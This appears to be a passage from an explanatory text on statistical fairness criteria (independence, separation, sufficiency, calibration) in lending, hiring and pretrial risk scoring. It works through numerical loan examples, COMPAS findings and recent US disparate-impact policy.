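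Hertweck and colleagues construct such a case, in which a severe congenital disorder is more common in one group because injustice has forced its members to live near polluting factories. A treatment during pregnancy cures the disorder but causes recurring migraines, and a test predicts the disorder perfectly. Equal treatment rates would mean leaving some affected children untreated or giving others migraines for nothing. No one would gain, even though the difference between the groups is unjust. Hertweck and colleagues argue that the case is relevant even to goods that nearly all applicants want, such as loans and jobs, because many such goods can also hurt. A place at a university, for instance, can be too demanding for the student.

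### Careless selection and missing applicants

A decision-maker can also satisfy independence by choosing well in one group and badly in the other. Suppose the lender keeps its present rule for group a and accepts 56% of group b by lottery. The selection rates match, but 86% of the borrowers in group a repay, compared with only 30% in group b, down from 63% under the original rule. The repayment record will then make group b look like bad borrowers.

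Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy when someone does it on purpose to justify future discrimination. They describe a milder version in hiring, where firms under audit interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones. Barocas and colleagues note that the same problem can arise without malice. A company that has mostly hired from group a understands that group better and has more data on it, so its model makes more mistakes about everyone else.

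A partial answer is that a lender who wants to make money has a reason to choose carefully. Dwork and colleagues offer a better one, which keeps parity and constrains how the decision-maker reaches it. Their method matches members of one group to members of the other, pairing similar people as far as possible, and treats each person roughly as it treats their matches. The matching covers everyone in both groups, so the selection rates are equal, and the strongest candidates in each group have similar chances. The method needs a trustworthy measure of how similar people are, which is hard to find.

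Independence also compares selection rates only among people who apply, so it does not account for those who are discouraged from applying. *Relative notions of fairness* gives the example of a group in which a random half of the would-be applicants stay away. The group's selection rate does not change, but it gets half as many loans. Selective discouragement is worse because it can raise the selection rate. If the lender persuaded about 320 of the 620 people it would refuse in group b not to apply, it would accept 380 of the remaining 680, or 56%, and reach parity without granting any more loans.

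Separation and sufficiency also fail to account for people who don't apply, if those people stay away at random, so this problem is no reason to prefer them to independence. An auditor can reduce it by comparing the people selected with everyone eligible instead of with the applicants. But this also holds the lender responsible for people who never wanted a loan.

### Conditional statistical parity

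Many people who reject equal selection rates overall would accept them among people with the same relevant qualifications. Conditional statistical parity requires equal rates among people who share the same value of some variable W: P(Ŷ = 1 | W = w, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | W = w, A = b) for every value w. If W is education, an employer may prefer graduates but must hire them at the same rate in every group, and the same applies to non-graduates.

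The result then depends on the choice of W. Suppose W is whether an applicant has a degree, 60% of group a and 30% of group b have one, and an employer hires every graduate and nobody else for a job that needs no degree. In both groups, the hiring rate is 100% among graduates and 0% among the rest, so the employer satisfies the criterion while hiring twice as large a share of group a as of group b. Barocas and colleagues warn against conditioning on the mechanism by which the decision-maker discriminates, as happens here.

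Several other definitions are special cases of conditional parity. The formula reduces to independence when there is no W, to separation when W is the outcome Y, and to Ŷ ⊥ A | X, the formula for fairness through unawareness, when W is all the features X. A lender can therefore attribute almost any gap in selection rates to other features by conditioning on enough of them. The credit model that Verma and Rubin tested failed parity but satisfied conditional parity when they held four features fixed. Whether this result shows that the model is fair depends on whether those four features are legitimate grounds for refusing credit. Selection rates can't establish that, but causal models offer one way to argue about it.

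### The four-fifths rule and disparate-impact law

American employment law has dealt with the same problem since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither had much to do with job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants. The Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits such practices even without intent to discriminate. Lawyers call this unequal effect disparate impact. Checking conditional parity among people who met the requirements would not have detected it.

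The four-fifths rule is a quick screen for disparate impact. It divides a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and a result below 80% counts as evidence of adverse impact. If the loan example were about hiring, the ratio would be 38/56, or 68%. To reach 80%, the employer would have to select 448 people from group b instead of 380. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) reports that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission used the rule as early as 1971. Four federal agencies adopted it in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. US credit law does not adopt the rule, as Narla notes.

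A low ratio does not by itself make a practice illegal. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of a lawsuit. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. The ratio bears only on the first step, and even there it can mislead. An employer who hires three of ten men and two of ten women has a ratio of 67%, but hiring one more woman would make the rates equal. The Guidelines allow for this, and also let smaller gaps count when they are statistically and practically significant. Hertweck and colleagues cite research showing that vendors of hiring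 algorithms nonetheless treat four-fifths as a hard constraint.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, uses the same ratio for disclosure. Employers who use automated hiring tools must obtain a yearly independent audit and publish impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but the law sets no minimum ratio. For tools that produce a score, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This checks independence at only one threshold, so a tool can look balanced at the median and still heavily favour one group among the top 5%, where an employer may make its selections.

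Federal policy has moved sharply against disparate impact since President Trump's executive order on it in April 2025. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that its Guidelines were unconstitutional. The Office argued that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than others, so employers who fear lawsuits will make decisions by race to even out the numbers. It cited *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out a promotion exam because white firefighters did better on it. Under the Office's reading, courts should presume that job requirements are job-related, and only irrational or arbitrary ones can create liability.

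The law already addresses part of this familiar worry about parity as a target. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 wrote disparate impact into Title VII and forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race. An employer with a low ratio therefore has to find a better test rather than lower the pass mark for one group. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the central legal question is whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. She also warns that, without guardrails, AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot adequately explain.

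Other agencies have followed the course the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took in April. The Education Department dropped its disparate-impact rule in July, as ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. By October the EEOC had sent its plan to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review, Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency projected in its published agenda that the rescission would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

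The EEOC, quoted in the National Law Review, says the rescission would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines. It also would not end employers' liability for disparate impact, since only Congress or the courts can do that. Because rejected applicants can still sue under Title VII, the experts quoted in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026) advise employers to keep comparing their selection rates.

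## Separation: equal error rates

Separation (R ⊥ A | Y) requires the score to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same outcome. For a yes-or-no decision, this means that every group has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) named this condition equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. The rule in the loan example satisfies it exactly, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups.

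The relaxations keep only part of this requirement. In the table, E stands for an average.

| Name | Formula | Meaning in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = y, A = b) for y = 0 and y = 1 | Repayers have equal chances of a loan, and so do defaulters |
| Equal opportunity | The same, for y = 1 only | Repayers have equal chances |
| Predictive equality | The same, for y = 0 only | Defaulters have equal chances |
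| Balance for the positive class | E[R ∣ Y = 1, A = a] = E[R ∣ Y = 1, A = b] | Repayers have equal average scores |
| Balance for the negative class | E[R ∣ Y = 0, A = a] = E[R ∣ Y = 0, A = b] | Defaulters have equal average scores |

In lending, equal opportunity protects people who would repay. In pretrial decisions, where a positive decision means detention, predictive equality protects people who would not be re-arrested.

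Balance compares only averages, so a balanced score can still lead to unequal decisions. Suppose every repayer in group a scores 0.7, while half of those in group b score 0.5 and half score 0.9. Both averages are 0.7, but a threshold of 0.8 accepts half of group b's repayers and none of group a's.

### The case for equal error rates

If loans are meant for people who will repay them, then all repayers have the same claim to one, whatever their group. Barocas and colleagues describe the outcome in this argument as a measure of merit, which assumes that the recorded outcome measures merit well. Separation lets a lender accept a larger share of a group in which a larger share of people repay. A perfect predictor therefore always satisfies separation, but it can violate independence. Separation also rules out the careless selection that independence permits. A lender who picks 56% of group b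 by lottery accepts about 56% of its repayers and 56% of its defaulters, compared with 80% and 20% in group a.

Another argument for separation is that the lender's mistakes should not harm one group more than another. Suppose the lender refused 20% of the repayers in group a and 40% of those in group b. Repayers in group b would then be refused twice as often because the lender failed to recognise them. This is worse if group b is already disadvantaged, because mistaken refusals add to the disadvantage.

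Barocas and colleagues argue that the two kinds of error do not matter equally, because unjustly denying someone freedom or opportunity is usually a more serious wrong than undue leniency. In bail decisions, they worry mainly about unequal detention of people who would not reoffend. Releasing people who do reoffend endangers the public, but they hold that this harm depends on the total number of such releases, not on how many come from each group. This argument favours the relaxation of separation that protects people with a good outcome. But it assumes that leniency harms the public at large. If the victims mostly belong to the same group as the person released, or if borrowers suffer from their own defaults, the division between groups matters too.

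Requiring equal error rates may also give decision-makers a reason to improve their predictions. Hardt and colleagues say that the requirement moves the burden of uncertainty from the people being judged to the decision-maker. Without it, a lender may find it unprofitable to collect better data on a small group and may refuse most of its members instead. The requirement makes poor predictions for that group cost the lender money, and the lender, unlike the applicants, can improve those predictions.

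### Building a rule with equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues also gave a method for turning any score into a decision that satisfies equalised odds. It adjusts the decision after training without changing the model, which engineers call post-processing. For example, suppose the lender has a perfectly accurate score with three values, and the base rates are still 60% and 30%.

| Chance of repaying | Group a | Group b |
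|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 people, 450 repay | 110 people, 99 repay |
| 50% | 250 people, 125 repay | 280 people, 140 repay |
| 10% | 250 people, 25 repay | 610 people, 61 repay |

Suppose also that a default costs the lender twice what a repaid loan earns, so the lender profits only from people whose chance of repaying is above two thirds. The method then has five steps.

1. Draw each group's ROC curve. Accepting only the people with a 90% chance gives a false positive rate of 50/400 = 12.5% and a true positive rate of 450/600 = 75% in group a. In group b, the rates are 11/700 = 1.6% and 99/300 = 33%. Accepting the people with a 50% chance as well gives each curve another point.
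2. Fill in the area under each curve. A lender can reach points between two thresholds by choosing between them at random. For example, accepting a random half of the people with a 90% chance halves both rates.
3. Find the overlap. Only the points under both curves are achievable in both groups. The upper edge of this region follows whichever curve is lower, which is group a's up to a false positive rate of 8% and group b's after that.
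4. Choose the cheapest point in the overlap. With these costs, it is the point where the curves cross, at a false positive rate of 8% and a true positive rate of 48%.
5. Find thresholds that reach this point in each group. In group a, the lender accepts 320 of the 500 people with a 90% chance, by lottery. In group b, it accepts all 110 people with a 90% chance and, again by lottery, 90 of the 280 with a 50% chance.

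Group a then has 288 repayers and 32 defaulters among its borrowers, and group b has 144 and 56. In each case, the borrowers include 48% of the group's repayers and 8% of its defaulters.

Equal opportunity is easier to achieve, because the lender only has to find points at the same height on the two curves. If the score varies continuously, one fixed threshold per group is enough, without a lottery. In this example, the lender still needs a lottery in group b because so many people share a score.

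| Rule | Accepted in group a | Accepted in group b | True positive rates | False positive rates | Profit, in repaid loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 500 with a 90% chance | 110 with a 90% chance | 75% and 33% | 12.5% and 1.6% | 427 |
| Equal opportunity | 500 with a 90% chance | 110 with a 90% chance, 252 with a 50% chance | 75% and 75% | 12.5% and 19.6% | 301 |
| Equalised odds | 320 with a 90% chance | 110 with a 90% chance, 90 with a 50% chance | 48% and 48% | 8% and 8% | 256 |

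A lender that has only a vendor's yes-or-no verdicts can use the same method. It chooses the probability of granting a loan after a yes and after a no in each group, four probabilities in all. Linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under constraints, finds the combination that equalises error rates at the lowest cost to the lender.

Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is the true chance of repayment given the applicant's features and group, the resulting rule is the best possible one with equal error rates, even compared with rules that use every feature. The proof shows how a lender can use only the score and group to imitate any rule based on full applications. For each applicant, the lender picks a random application from someone with the same score and group and applies the rule to that one instead. People who share a score and group all have the same chance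 of repaying, so the swap changes neither the error rates nor the cost.

A score close to the best possible one gives a nearly optimal rule. If, for every combination of group and outcome, the share of people above any given threshold differs by at most d between the actual score and the best one, the rule's expected loss is at most 2√2 × d above the optimum. This assumes losses are scaled so that no mistake has a loss greater than 1. For d = 0.01, the bound is about 0.028. Barocas and colleagues report the conventional wisdom that some common methods, such as gradient-boosted decision trees, often come close to the best score on tables with many more rows than columns.

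The guarantee compares the rule only with other rules that satisfy separation. It doesn't limit the loss from requiring separation, which in the example is 40% of the lender's profit. The method also relies on openly different thresholds for each group, and American employers may not set different thresholds by race.

### Infra-marginality

In the example, a single threshold approves loans for 75% of repayers in group a and 33% of those in group b, even though the score is perfectly accurate and the lender treats everyone with the same score alike. The rates differ because 201 of the 300 repayers in group b had only a 50% or 10% chance of repaying, compared with 150 of the 600 in group a, and nobody could have identified these repayers in advance. Balance fails too, since repayers' average score is 0.78 in group a and 0.55 in group b.

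Economists and statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. The margin is the cut-off between acceptance and refusal, and a natural test of fairness is whether everyone faces the same cut-off. But error rates also include people far from the margin, so they depend on how risk is distributed within each group. The problem arises with human decisions too, and *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) cites police stops in North Carolina as an example.

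Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) conclude in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that unequal error rates reflect the groups' risk distributions more than the quality of the decisions. They recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using group membership if it helps, and then usually applying one threshold to everyone. They allow exceptions, for instance if detention does more harm in one group than in another.

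They also argue that forcing error rates to be equal can hurt both groups. Under the equalised-odds rule above, the lender refuses 180 people in group a who have a 90% chance of repaying, but lends to 90 people in group b who have a 50% chance, 45 of whom default. If a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns, the most profitable way to satisfy equal opportunity is to refuse 280 of the 500 best applicants in group a without helping anyone in group b, and the most profitable way to satisfy equalised odds is to stop lending.

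Corbett-Davies and Goel use real data from Broward County, Florida, the source of the dispute over the COMPAS risk score. Police there re-arrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel suppose that detention is worthwhile when the risk of a violent offence exceeds 25%. The best rule with equal false positive rates would then use a threshold of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. They give the 17% threshold to Black defendants, but this must be a slip, since they go on to say that white defendants face the overly strict standard. The rule would needlessly jail white defendants with a 20% risk and release Black defendants with a 28% risk. If the victims of violent crime mostly live in the same community as the offender, that leniency would mostly harm Black communities.

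The same data weaken the argument that equal error rates encourage better prediction. The area under the ROC curve was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so poorer information did not cause the higher false positive rate for Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel then deliberately worsened the predictions for Black defendants by giving low-risk and high-risk people the average of their scores. The false positive rates became equal when the area had fallen to 0.57, barely better than guessing. This is a serious problem for predictive equality used alone, but less of one for equalised odds, because such a poor score would almost certainly identify a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffend, making the true positive rates unequal.

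A false positive rate can also fall while a group's situation gets worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors start charging more Black people with minor drug offences, and that judges release them all before trial because they pose little risk of violence. Suppose judges had been detaining 100 of the 500 Black defendants who would not commit a violent offence. If 500 new defendants who would not commit one either are charged and released, the false positive rate falls from 20% to 10%, although nobody is better off.

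### Replies to the critics

Hellman (2020), a law professor, accepts much of this criticism in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* but still thinks that error rates matter. She wants the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate to be the same in every group. In the loan example, this ratio is 20% to 20% in both groups. Equal error rates imply equal ratios, so this requirement is weaker than separation.

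The ratio is meant to reflect how a decision-maker weighs one kind of mistake against the other. Airport security tolerates many needless searches to avoid missing one terrorist, while criminal courts would rather free ten guilty people than convict one innocent person. A court that used the ten-to-one standard for white defendants and a harsher one for Black defendants would be discriminating. But Hellman concedes that unequal ratios do not prove such discrimination, because the standard applies to people with the same amount of evidence against them, while the error rates cover everyone. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, a court with the ten-to-one standard should free far more than ten people for each one it convicted.

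Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason to investigate, and to spend more on checking whether the data are accurate, since arrest records partly reflect where the police look. Decisions based on accurate data can also make an earlier injustice worse. Suppose that prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that counts the abuse against them harms them again because of a wrong that someone else did to them. Hellman calls this compounding injustice.

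A critic could answer that the base rates already raise these questions, so comparing error rates adds nothing. Hellman's response is that error rates show how a difference in base rates affects people, which makes the questions more important. This seems right, but it supports using error rates only as a warning sign, not as a definition of fairness. An auditor who investigates and finds accurate data and no past injustice would have no reason left to equalise them.

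Hellman disagrees with the legal scholar Aziz Huq about whom to count when judging whether a risk score is fair. Huq would ask whether the score does more good than harm to a minority group as a whole, including members who might become victims of crime. Hellman's counterexample is an exam that gives many well-prepared men low grades. Men who did not take the exam benefit because they face less competition for jobs, but that does not make the exam fair to the men who took it. The example supports her point about fairness between the people scored, though a legislator deciding whether to use a risk score would still need Huq's calculation.

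Barocas and colleagues call equal error rates the hardest of the main criteria to connect to a moral principle, but they still see a link to equality of opportunity. Mistakenly detaining a defendant also harms the defendant's family and neighbours, so a group with more mistaken detentions may fall further behind. Error rates roughly measure that burden, and the right response depends on why the rates differ between groups.

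Error rates may differ between groups because the score separates good and bad risks poorly within one of them. Better data can then reduce the gap, and Barocas and colleagues think regulators may reasonably make the decision-maker pay for that data. Better data may not help if the groups have different base rates. Barocas and colleagues give the example of borrowers who default mainly because they unexpectedly lose their jobs. If one group holds less secure jobs and nobody can foresee the layoffs, even the best score will have unequal error rates.

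The lender could then use a more lenient threshold for that group and leave everyone else's unchanged. Nobody would lose a loan, but the lender would treat people with equal risk differently and might lose too much money to stay in business. Barocas and colleagues do not think there is a general answer to whether this is justified. If the gap is large and nothing reduces it, they suggest the institution should perhaps stop using predictions for this purpose. Courts could do this for pretrial detention, but judges would still have to decide whom to release, and their error rates could be unequal too.

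Hellman supports a different remedy, proposed by Sandra Mayson, which is to make the mistakes less harmful. If a high risk score led to help with housing or work instead of jail, a higher false positive rate would be much less concerning.

### Predictions and perception

The objection from infra-marginality is much weaker when the answer already exists and a good system could find it, as in deciding whether a photograph shows a certain person or which language someone is using. Barocas and colleagues contrast these perception tasks with predictions about loans or crime. Little of the uncertainty in perception tasks is unavoidable, and nobody is more or less qualified to be recognised. A group's risk distribution therefore cannot excuse a face recognition system that fails more often for that group.

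Critics of separation seem to agree about such cases. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite research showing that commercial programs had difficulty identifying the gender of dark-skinned people, and suggest that the training data contained too few dark-skinned faces. The remedy is to collect better data, which doesn't require setting a different threshold for each group. Equal error rates are therefore a much better standard for perception than for prediction.

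### How much predictive value separation costs

*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* uses mutual information to describe, in general, how much predictive value is lost by requiring separation. It measures a score's predictive value by I(R; Y), the number of bits the score provides about the outcome, and the violation of separation by I(R; A | Y), the number of bits the score provides about a person's group once the outcome is known. The violation is zero exactly when separation holds. In the original loan example, the lender's decision provides 0.275 of the 0.993 bits needed to remove all uncertainty about repayment, and the violation is zero.

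The frontier is the highest predictive value achievable at each level of violation. One theorem shows that each further equal reduction in the violation lowers predictive value by at least as much as the one before. A decision-maker can toss a coin to choose between two models and record the result. This averages both their predictive values and their violations, so the frontier never dips below a straight line between two of its points and cannot get flatter as the violation approaches zero.

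Another theorem applies when the features are independent of the group given the outcome (X ⊥ A | Y) and every outcome is possible in every group. Under these conditions, the best score that satisfies complete separation is no more informative than the best score that ignores the group.

The original loan example meets both conditions if the lender's yes-or-no verdict is the only feature. If the lender combines this verdict with the applicant's group, the score for an accepted applicant is 86% in group a and 63% in group b, and the score for a refused applicant is 27% and 10%, respectively. This score provides 0.319 bits about repayment but violates separation. To satisfy separation completely, the lender must use the verdict alone, which provides 0.275 bits, about 14% less.

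Real data often fails to meet the theorem's strict conditions because features differ between groups even among people with the same outcome. A model that ignores the group can then violate separation too. The theorem also does not cover profit, which depends on the cost of each kind of mistake.

Experiments in the same paper show that the loss of predictive value varies greatly between datasets. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, and on the COMPAS data, predictive value fell gradually as the violation approached zero. On a bank-marketing dataset of about 45,000 records, removing most of the violation reduced predictive value only slightly, but removing the last of it caused a very large drop. A bank with data like these could keep almost all of the predictive value by tolerating a very small violation.

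## Sufficiency: scores that mean the same in every group

Sufficiency (Y ⊥ A | R) requires that people with the same score have the positive outcome at the same rate in every group: P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b) for every score r. Once the lender has the score, learning the applicant's group does not improve the prediction.

For a yes-or-no decision, sufficiency means that positive and negative predictive values are each the same in every group. The loan rule meets neither condition. Its positive predictive value is 86% in group a and 63% in group b, and its negative predictive value is 73% in group a and 90% in group b.

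Predictive parity relaxes sufficiency by requiring only equal positive predictive values. Grazioso and colleagues defend it by arguing that people who rely on predictions mostly need the positive ones to be right, such as a prediction that a patient is ill or that a loan is safe. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) also lists the opposite relaxation, which requires equal false omission rates. In lending, this rate is the share of refused applicants who would have repaid, so it matters more to the applicants who were refused. A perfect predictor satisfies both relaxations, because everyone it accepts repays and everyone it refuses would default.

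### Calibration

A score can satisfy sufficiency without being a probability. For example, a lender could give applicants letter grades of A, B or C. A score is calibrated if P(Y = 1 | R = r) = r, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 repay. Calibration by group requires the same within each group: P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r for every r and every a.

A score can be calibrated overall but not by group. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, imagine 100 released prisoners with a score of 0.8, of whom 80 reoffend. If 81 of the prisoners are men, and all 80 who reoffend are men, the score is right for the 100 people together but too low for the men and much too high for the 19 women. Even a score calibrated by group describes only sets of people. Barocas and colleagues warn against reading it as one individual's probability, since people with the same score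 can differ in ways the score does not capture.

Calibration by group implies sufficiency, because the outcome frequency at score r is r in every group. A sufficient score may not be calibrated by group, but relabelling its values can make it so.

1. Let ℓ(r) be the share of people with score r who have the positive outcome. By sufficiency, this share is the same in every group, so one function ℓ works for all of them.
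2. Replace each score r with ℓ(r).
3. Take the members of any one group whose new score is s. Their old scores may have differed, but at each old score a fraction s of them had the positive outcome. A fraction s of them all therefore has it, which is calibration by group.

Corbett-Davies and Goel give the extreme example of the score 1 − r(x), which ranks everyone backwards. It satisfies sufficiency, and relabelling turns it back into r(x), the best possible score.

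Relabelling scores does not require knowing anyone's group. But when a score violates sufficiency, one relabelling for everyone usually cannot fix it, so engineers have to recalibrate each group separately. They often use Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the old score alone.

### The case for equal meaning

Suppose 30% of defendants with a risk score of 0.3 reoffend in group a, but only 15% in group b. A judge who takes the score at face value will think these group b defendants are twice as likely to reoffend as they are, and may detain some of them while releasing riskier people from group a. A judge who knows about the discrepancy has a reason to check each defendant's group and treat people with the same score differently.

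The philosopher Brian Hedden concludes that calibration by group is the only statistical criterion that fairness requires, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. On his view, if the same score is different evidence depending on a person's group, using it means treating people differently because of their group.

The same COMPAS risk score corresponds to a higher risk for men than for women, because COMPAS does not take sex into account and women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that in Broward County, women with a score of seven out of ten reoffended less than 50% of the time and men with the same score more than 60%. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. Some judges reportedly mentally lower women's scores, and Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for the two sexes, a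 practice its Supreme Court accepted in 2016.

The same score comes much closer to sufficiency when defendants are grouped by race. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) reports that 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants who scored seven reoffended. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, defended the score on similar grounds.

Hu (2024) objects in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that everyone belongs to many groups at once. Only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for all of them, because the people that any other predictor gets wrong form a group for which it is miscalibrated. A Black woman with a COMPAS score of seven has an estimated risk of 61% based on the figures for her race, but below 50% based on the figures for her sex. Calibration by race gives no reason to prefer the first estimate. Philosophers call this the reference class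 problem.

Hu's argument seems right about what a score means for a particular person. Under sufficiency, though, a judge who has only the score and the defendant's race still gains nothing by using race. This weaker guarantee is useful, but real judges know more, and race can become informative again once they take sex into account.

Loi and Heitz question whether it is always unfair for a score to mean different things in different groups. They count a practice as discrimination only if it leaves a group worse off. In one of their cases, a recommendation system leaves a group worse off by giving people scores that violate sufficiency. In another, a decision-maker also uses scores that violate sufficiency, but the error rates are equal and neither group is worse off. They conclude that neither kind of example generalises. The argument about misled judges therefore still holds, but only where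 someone acts on the score and the mistake harms people.

### Sufficiency as a by-product of training

Engineers often get sufficiency without trying. The best possible score, r(x), is calibrated for every group that can be identified from the features. Among members of such a group with a score of 0.7, 70% of the people with each combination of features repay, so 70% of them repay overall. Training approximates r(x), so it tends to produce a score with the same property.

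The argument fails if the features do not reveal the group. Suppose a second lender knows only whether the lender in the loan example said yes or no to each person. Of the 940 people with a yes, 720 repay, so the best score for them is 77%. This is too low for group a, where 86% repay, and too high for group b, where 63% do. Proxies, which defeat fairness through unawareness, help here because the more completely the other features encode the group, the closer a model without the group column can come to sufficiency.

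Barocas and colleagues tested this on income data from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey for California, Texas and Florida. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, using a standard software library and no adjustment for fairness. On data kept out of training, the outcome frequencies were very close to the scores among white, Black and Asian people, and among women and men.

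Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove a limit on how far a score can depart from sufficiency. They define two gaps:

- The calibration gap is the average distance between a person's score and the outcome frequency among people with the same score and group.
- The sufficiency gap is the average distance between that frequency and the frequency among everyone with the same score.

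Neither gap can exceed 4√((L − L*)/κ). Here L is the score's average loss, the penalty for wrong predictions, which training is meant to minimise. L* is the lowest average loss possible for a score that uses both the features and the group. The constant κ depends on the type of loss and equals 1 for squared error, (R − Y)².

With squared error, an excess loss of 0.0001 guarantees gaps of at most 4 percentage points. An excess loss of 0.01 guarantees only that gaps are at most 40 points, which is nearly useless, although the actual gaps can be much smaller. For example, the second lender's score has an excess loss of about 0.01 and a calibration gap of about 10 points. The guarantee is also weaker for small groups. If a group makes up 4% of the population, an excess loss of 0.0001 allows a gap of up to 10 points in that group.

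The excess loss has three possible sources: too little training data, a type of model too simple to approximate the best score, and features that lack relevant information about the group. More data can fix only the first. Even then, in the worst case the gaps shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so cutting them to a tenth would take a hundred times as much data.

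Liu and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on the Adult dataset of 48,842 people to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They divided the scores into ten bands and compared the outcome frequencies by sex and by race. The groups' confidence intervals overlapped in every band, even when the model did not use group membership. Overlap is weak evidence of equality when a group is small, because its intervals are wide. It is more telling that the sufficiency gap shrank as they added training data, while the violation of separation did not.

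Barocas and colleagues conclude that requiring sufficiency would not change current practice much. Liu and colleagues argue that calibration by group is an appropriate standard only where one expects ordinary machine learning, given enough data, to be fair. An explicit correction can even make a model worse. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites experiments in which ordinary calibrated models did better across many subgroups than models with a separate correction step, which uses up some of the training data.

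Requiring sufficiency therefore changes little, but testing for it is still useful. A model that fails the test, as COMPAS does for women, probably lacks data, flexibility or information about the group, and an engineer can often supply what is missing.

### Calibrated but uninformative scores

A score can be calibrated by group and still be useless for telling apart applicants within a group. Suppose a lender gives a score of 0.6 to everyone in group a and 0.3 to everyone in group b. The score is calibrated by group because these are the groups' base rates. With a threshold of one half, the lender would accept everyone in group a and nobody in group b. Liu and colleagues call this kind of score pathological.

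Defenders can reply that sufficiency was never meant to be the only requirement, and that a lender should also predict as accurately as possible. This answers the example well, but defenders who say this concede that calibration alone cannot show that a score is fair.

Corbett-Davies and Goel describe how a lender could exploit this deliberately, by using only ZIP codes and ignoring each applicant's income and credit history. Suppose there are two ZIP codes, North and South. In both groups, 80% of applicants from North and 50% from South repay. Of the 1,000 applicants in group a, 900 live in North, while 900 of the 1,000 in group b live in South. Using credit histories, the lender could divide the South applicants in each group into one half with a 90% chance of repaying and another with a 10% chance, but credit histories would not improve predictions for North. The costs are the same as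 in the three-valued example in the section on separation, so the lender's threshold is again two thirds.

| Information used | Accepted in group a | Accepted in group b |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP code only | 900 | 100 |
| ZIP code and credit history | 950 | 550 |

Both scores are calibrated by group, and the lender applies the same threshold to everyone. But it ignores credit histories, so it refuses 450 people in group b who have a 90% chance of repaying, compared with 50 in group a. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people in minority neighbourhoods.

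A decision-maker can also withhold information about one group only. In an example from *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants would reoffend, and a judge detains anyone whose risk is above 30%. The risk tool uses prior arrests to give Black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated by group, yet the judge detains the Black defendants who score 40% and no white defendants.

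The ZIP code lender refuses 500 good applicants, of whom 450 would repay and 50 would default. Since each default cancels out the profit on two repaid loans, the policy costs the lender the profit on 350 loans. Corbett-Davies and Goel treat this sacrifice of profit as a sign of discrimination in the economic sense, though they note that an inexperienced designer could leave out the same information by accident. In either case, an auditor cannot detect the problem from scores, groups and outcomes alone, and also needs to know what other information was available and how much it would have improved the predictions.

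### From calibrated scores to decisions

Applying one threshold to a calibrated score usually makes the predictive values differ between groups, because the groups' scores are distributed differently. The three-valued score, for example, is calibrated by group, but group a has many more people at the top value and group b has many more at the bottom.

| Who gets a loan | Repayers among accepted, a and b | Repayers among refused, a and b |
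|---|---|---|
| People with a 90% chance | 90% and 90% | 30% and 23% |
| People with a 90% or 50% chance | 77% and 61% | 10% and 10% |

A threshold puts people with different scores into the same category. The share of repayers in that category is the average score of everyone in it, which depends on how each group's scores are distributed. This explains an apparent disagreement that *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes. Some researchers write that ordinary training satisfies sufficiency, and others that a calibrated model can violate predictive parity. Both are right, because the first claim is about scores and the second is about decisions.

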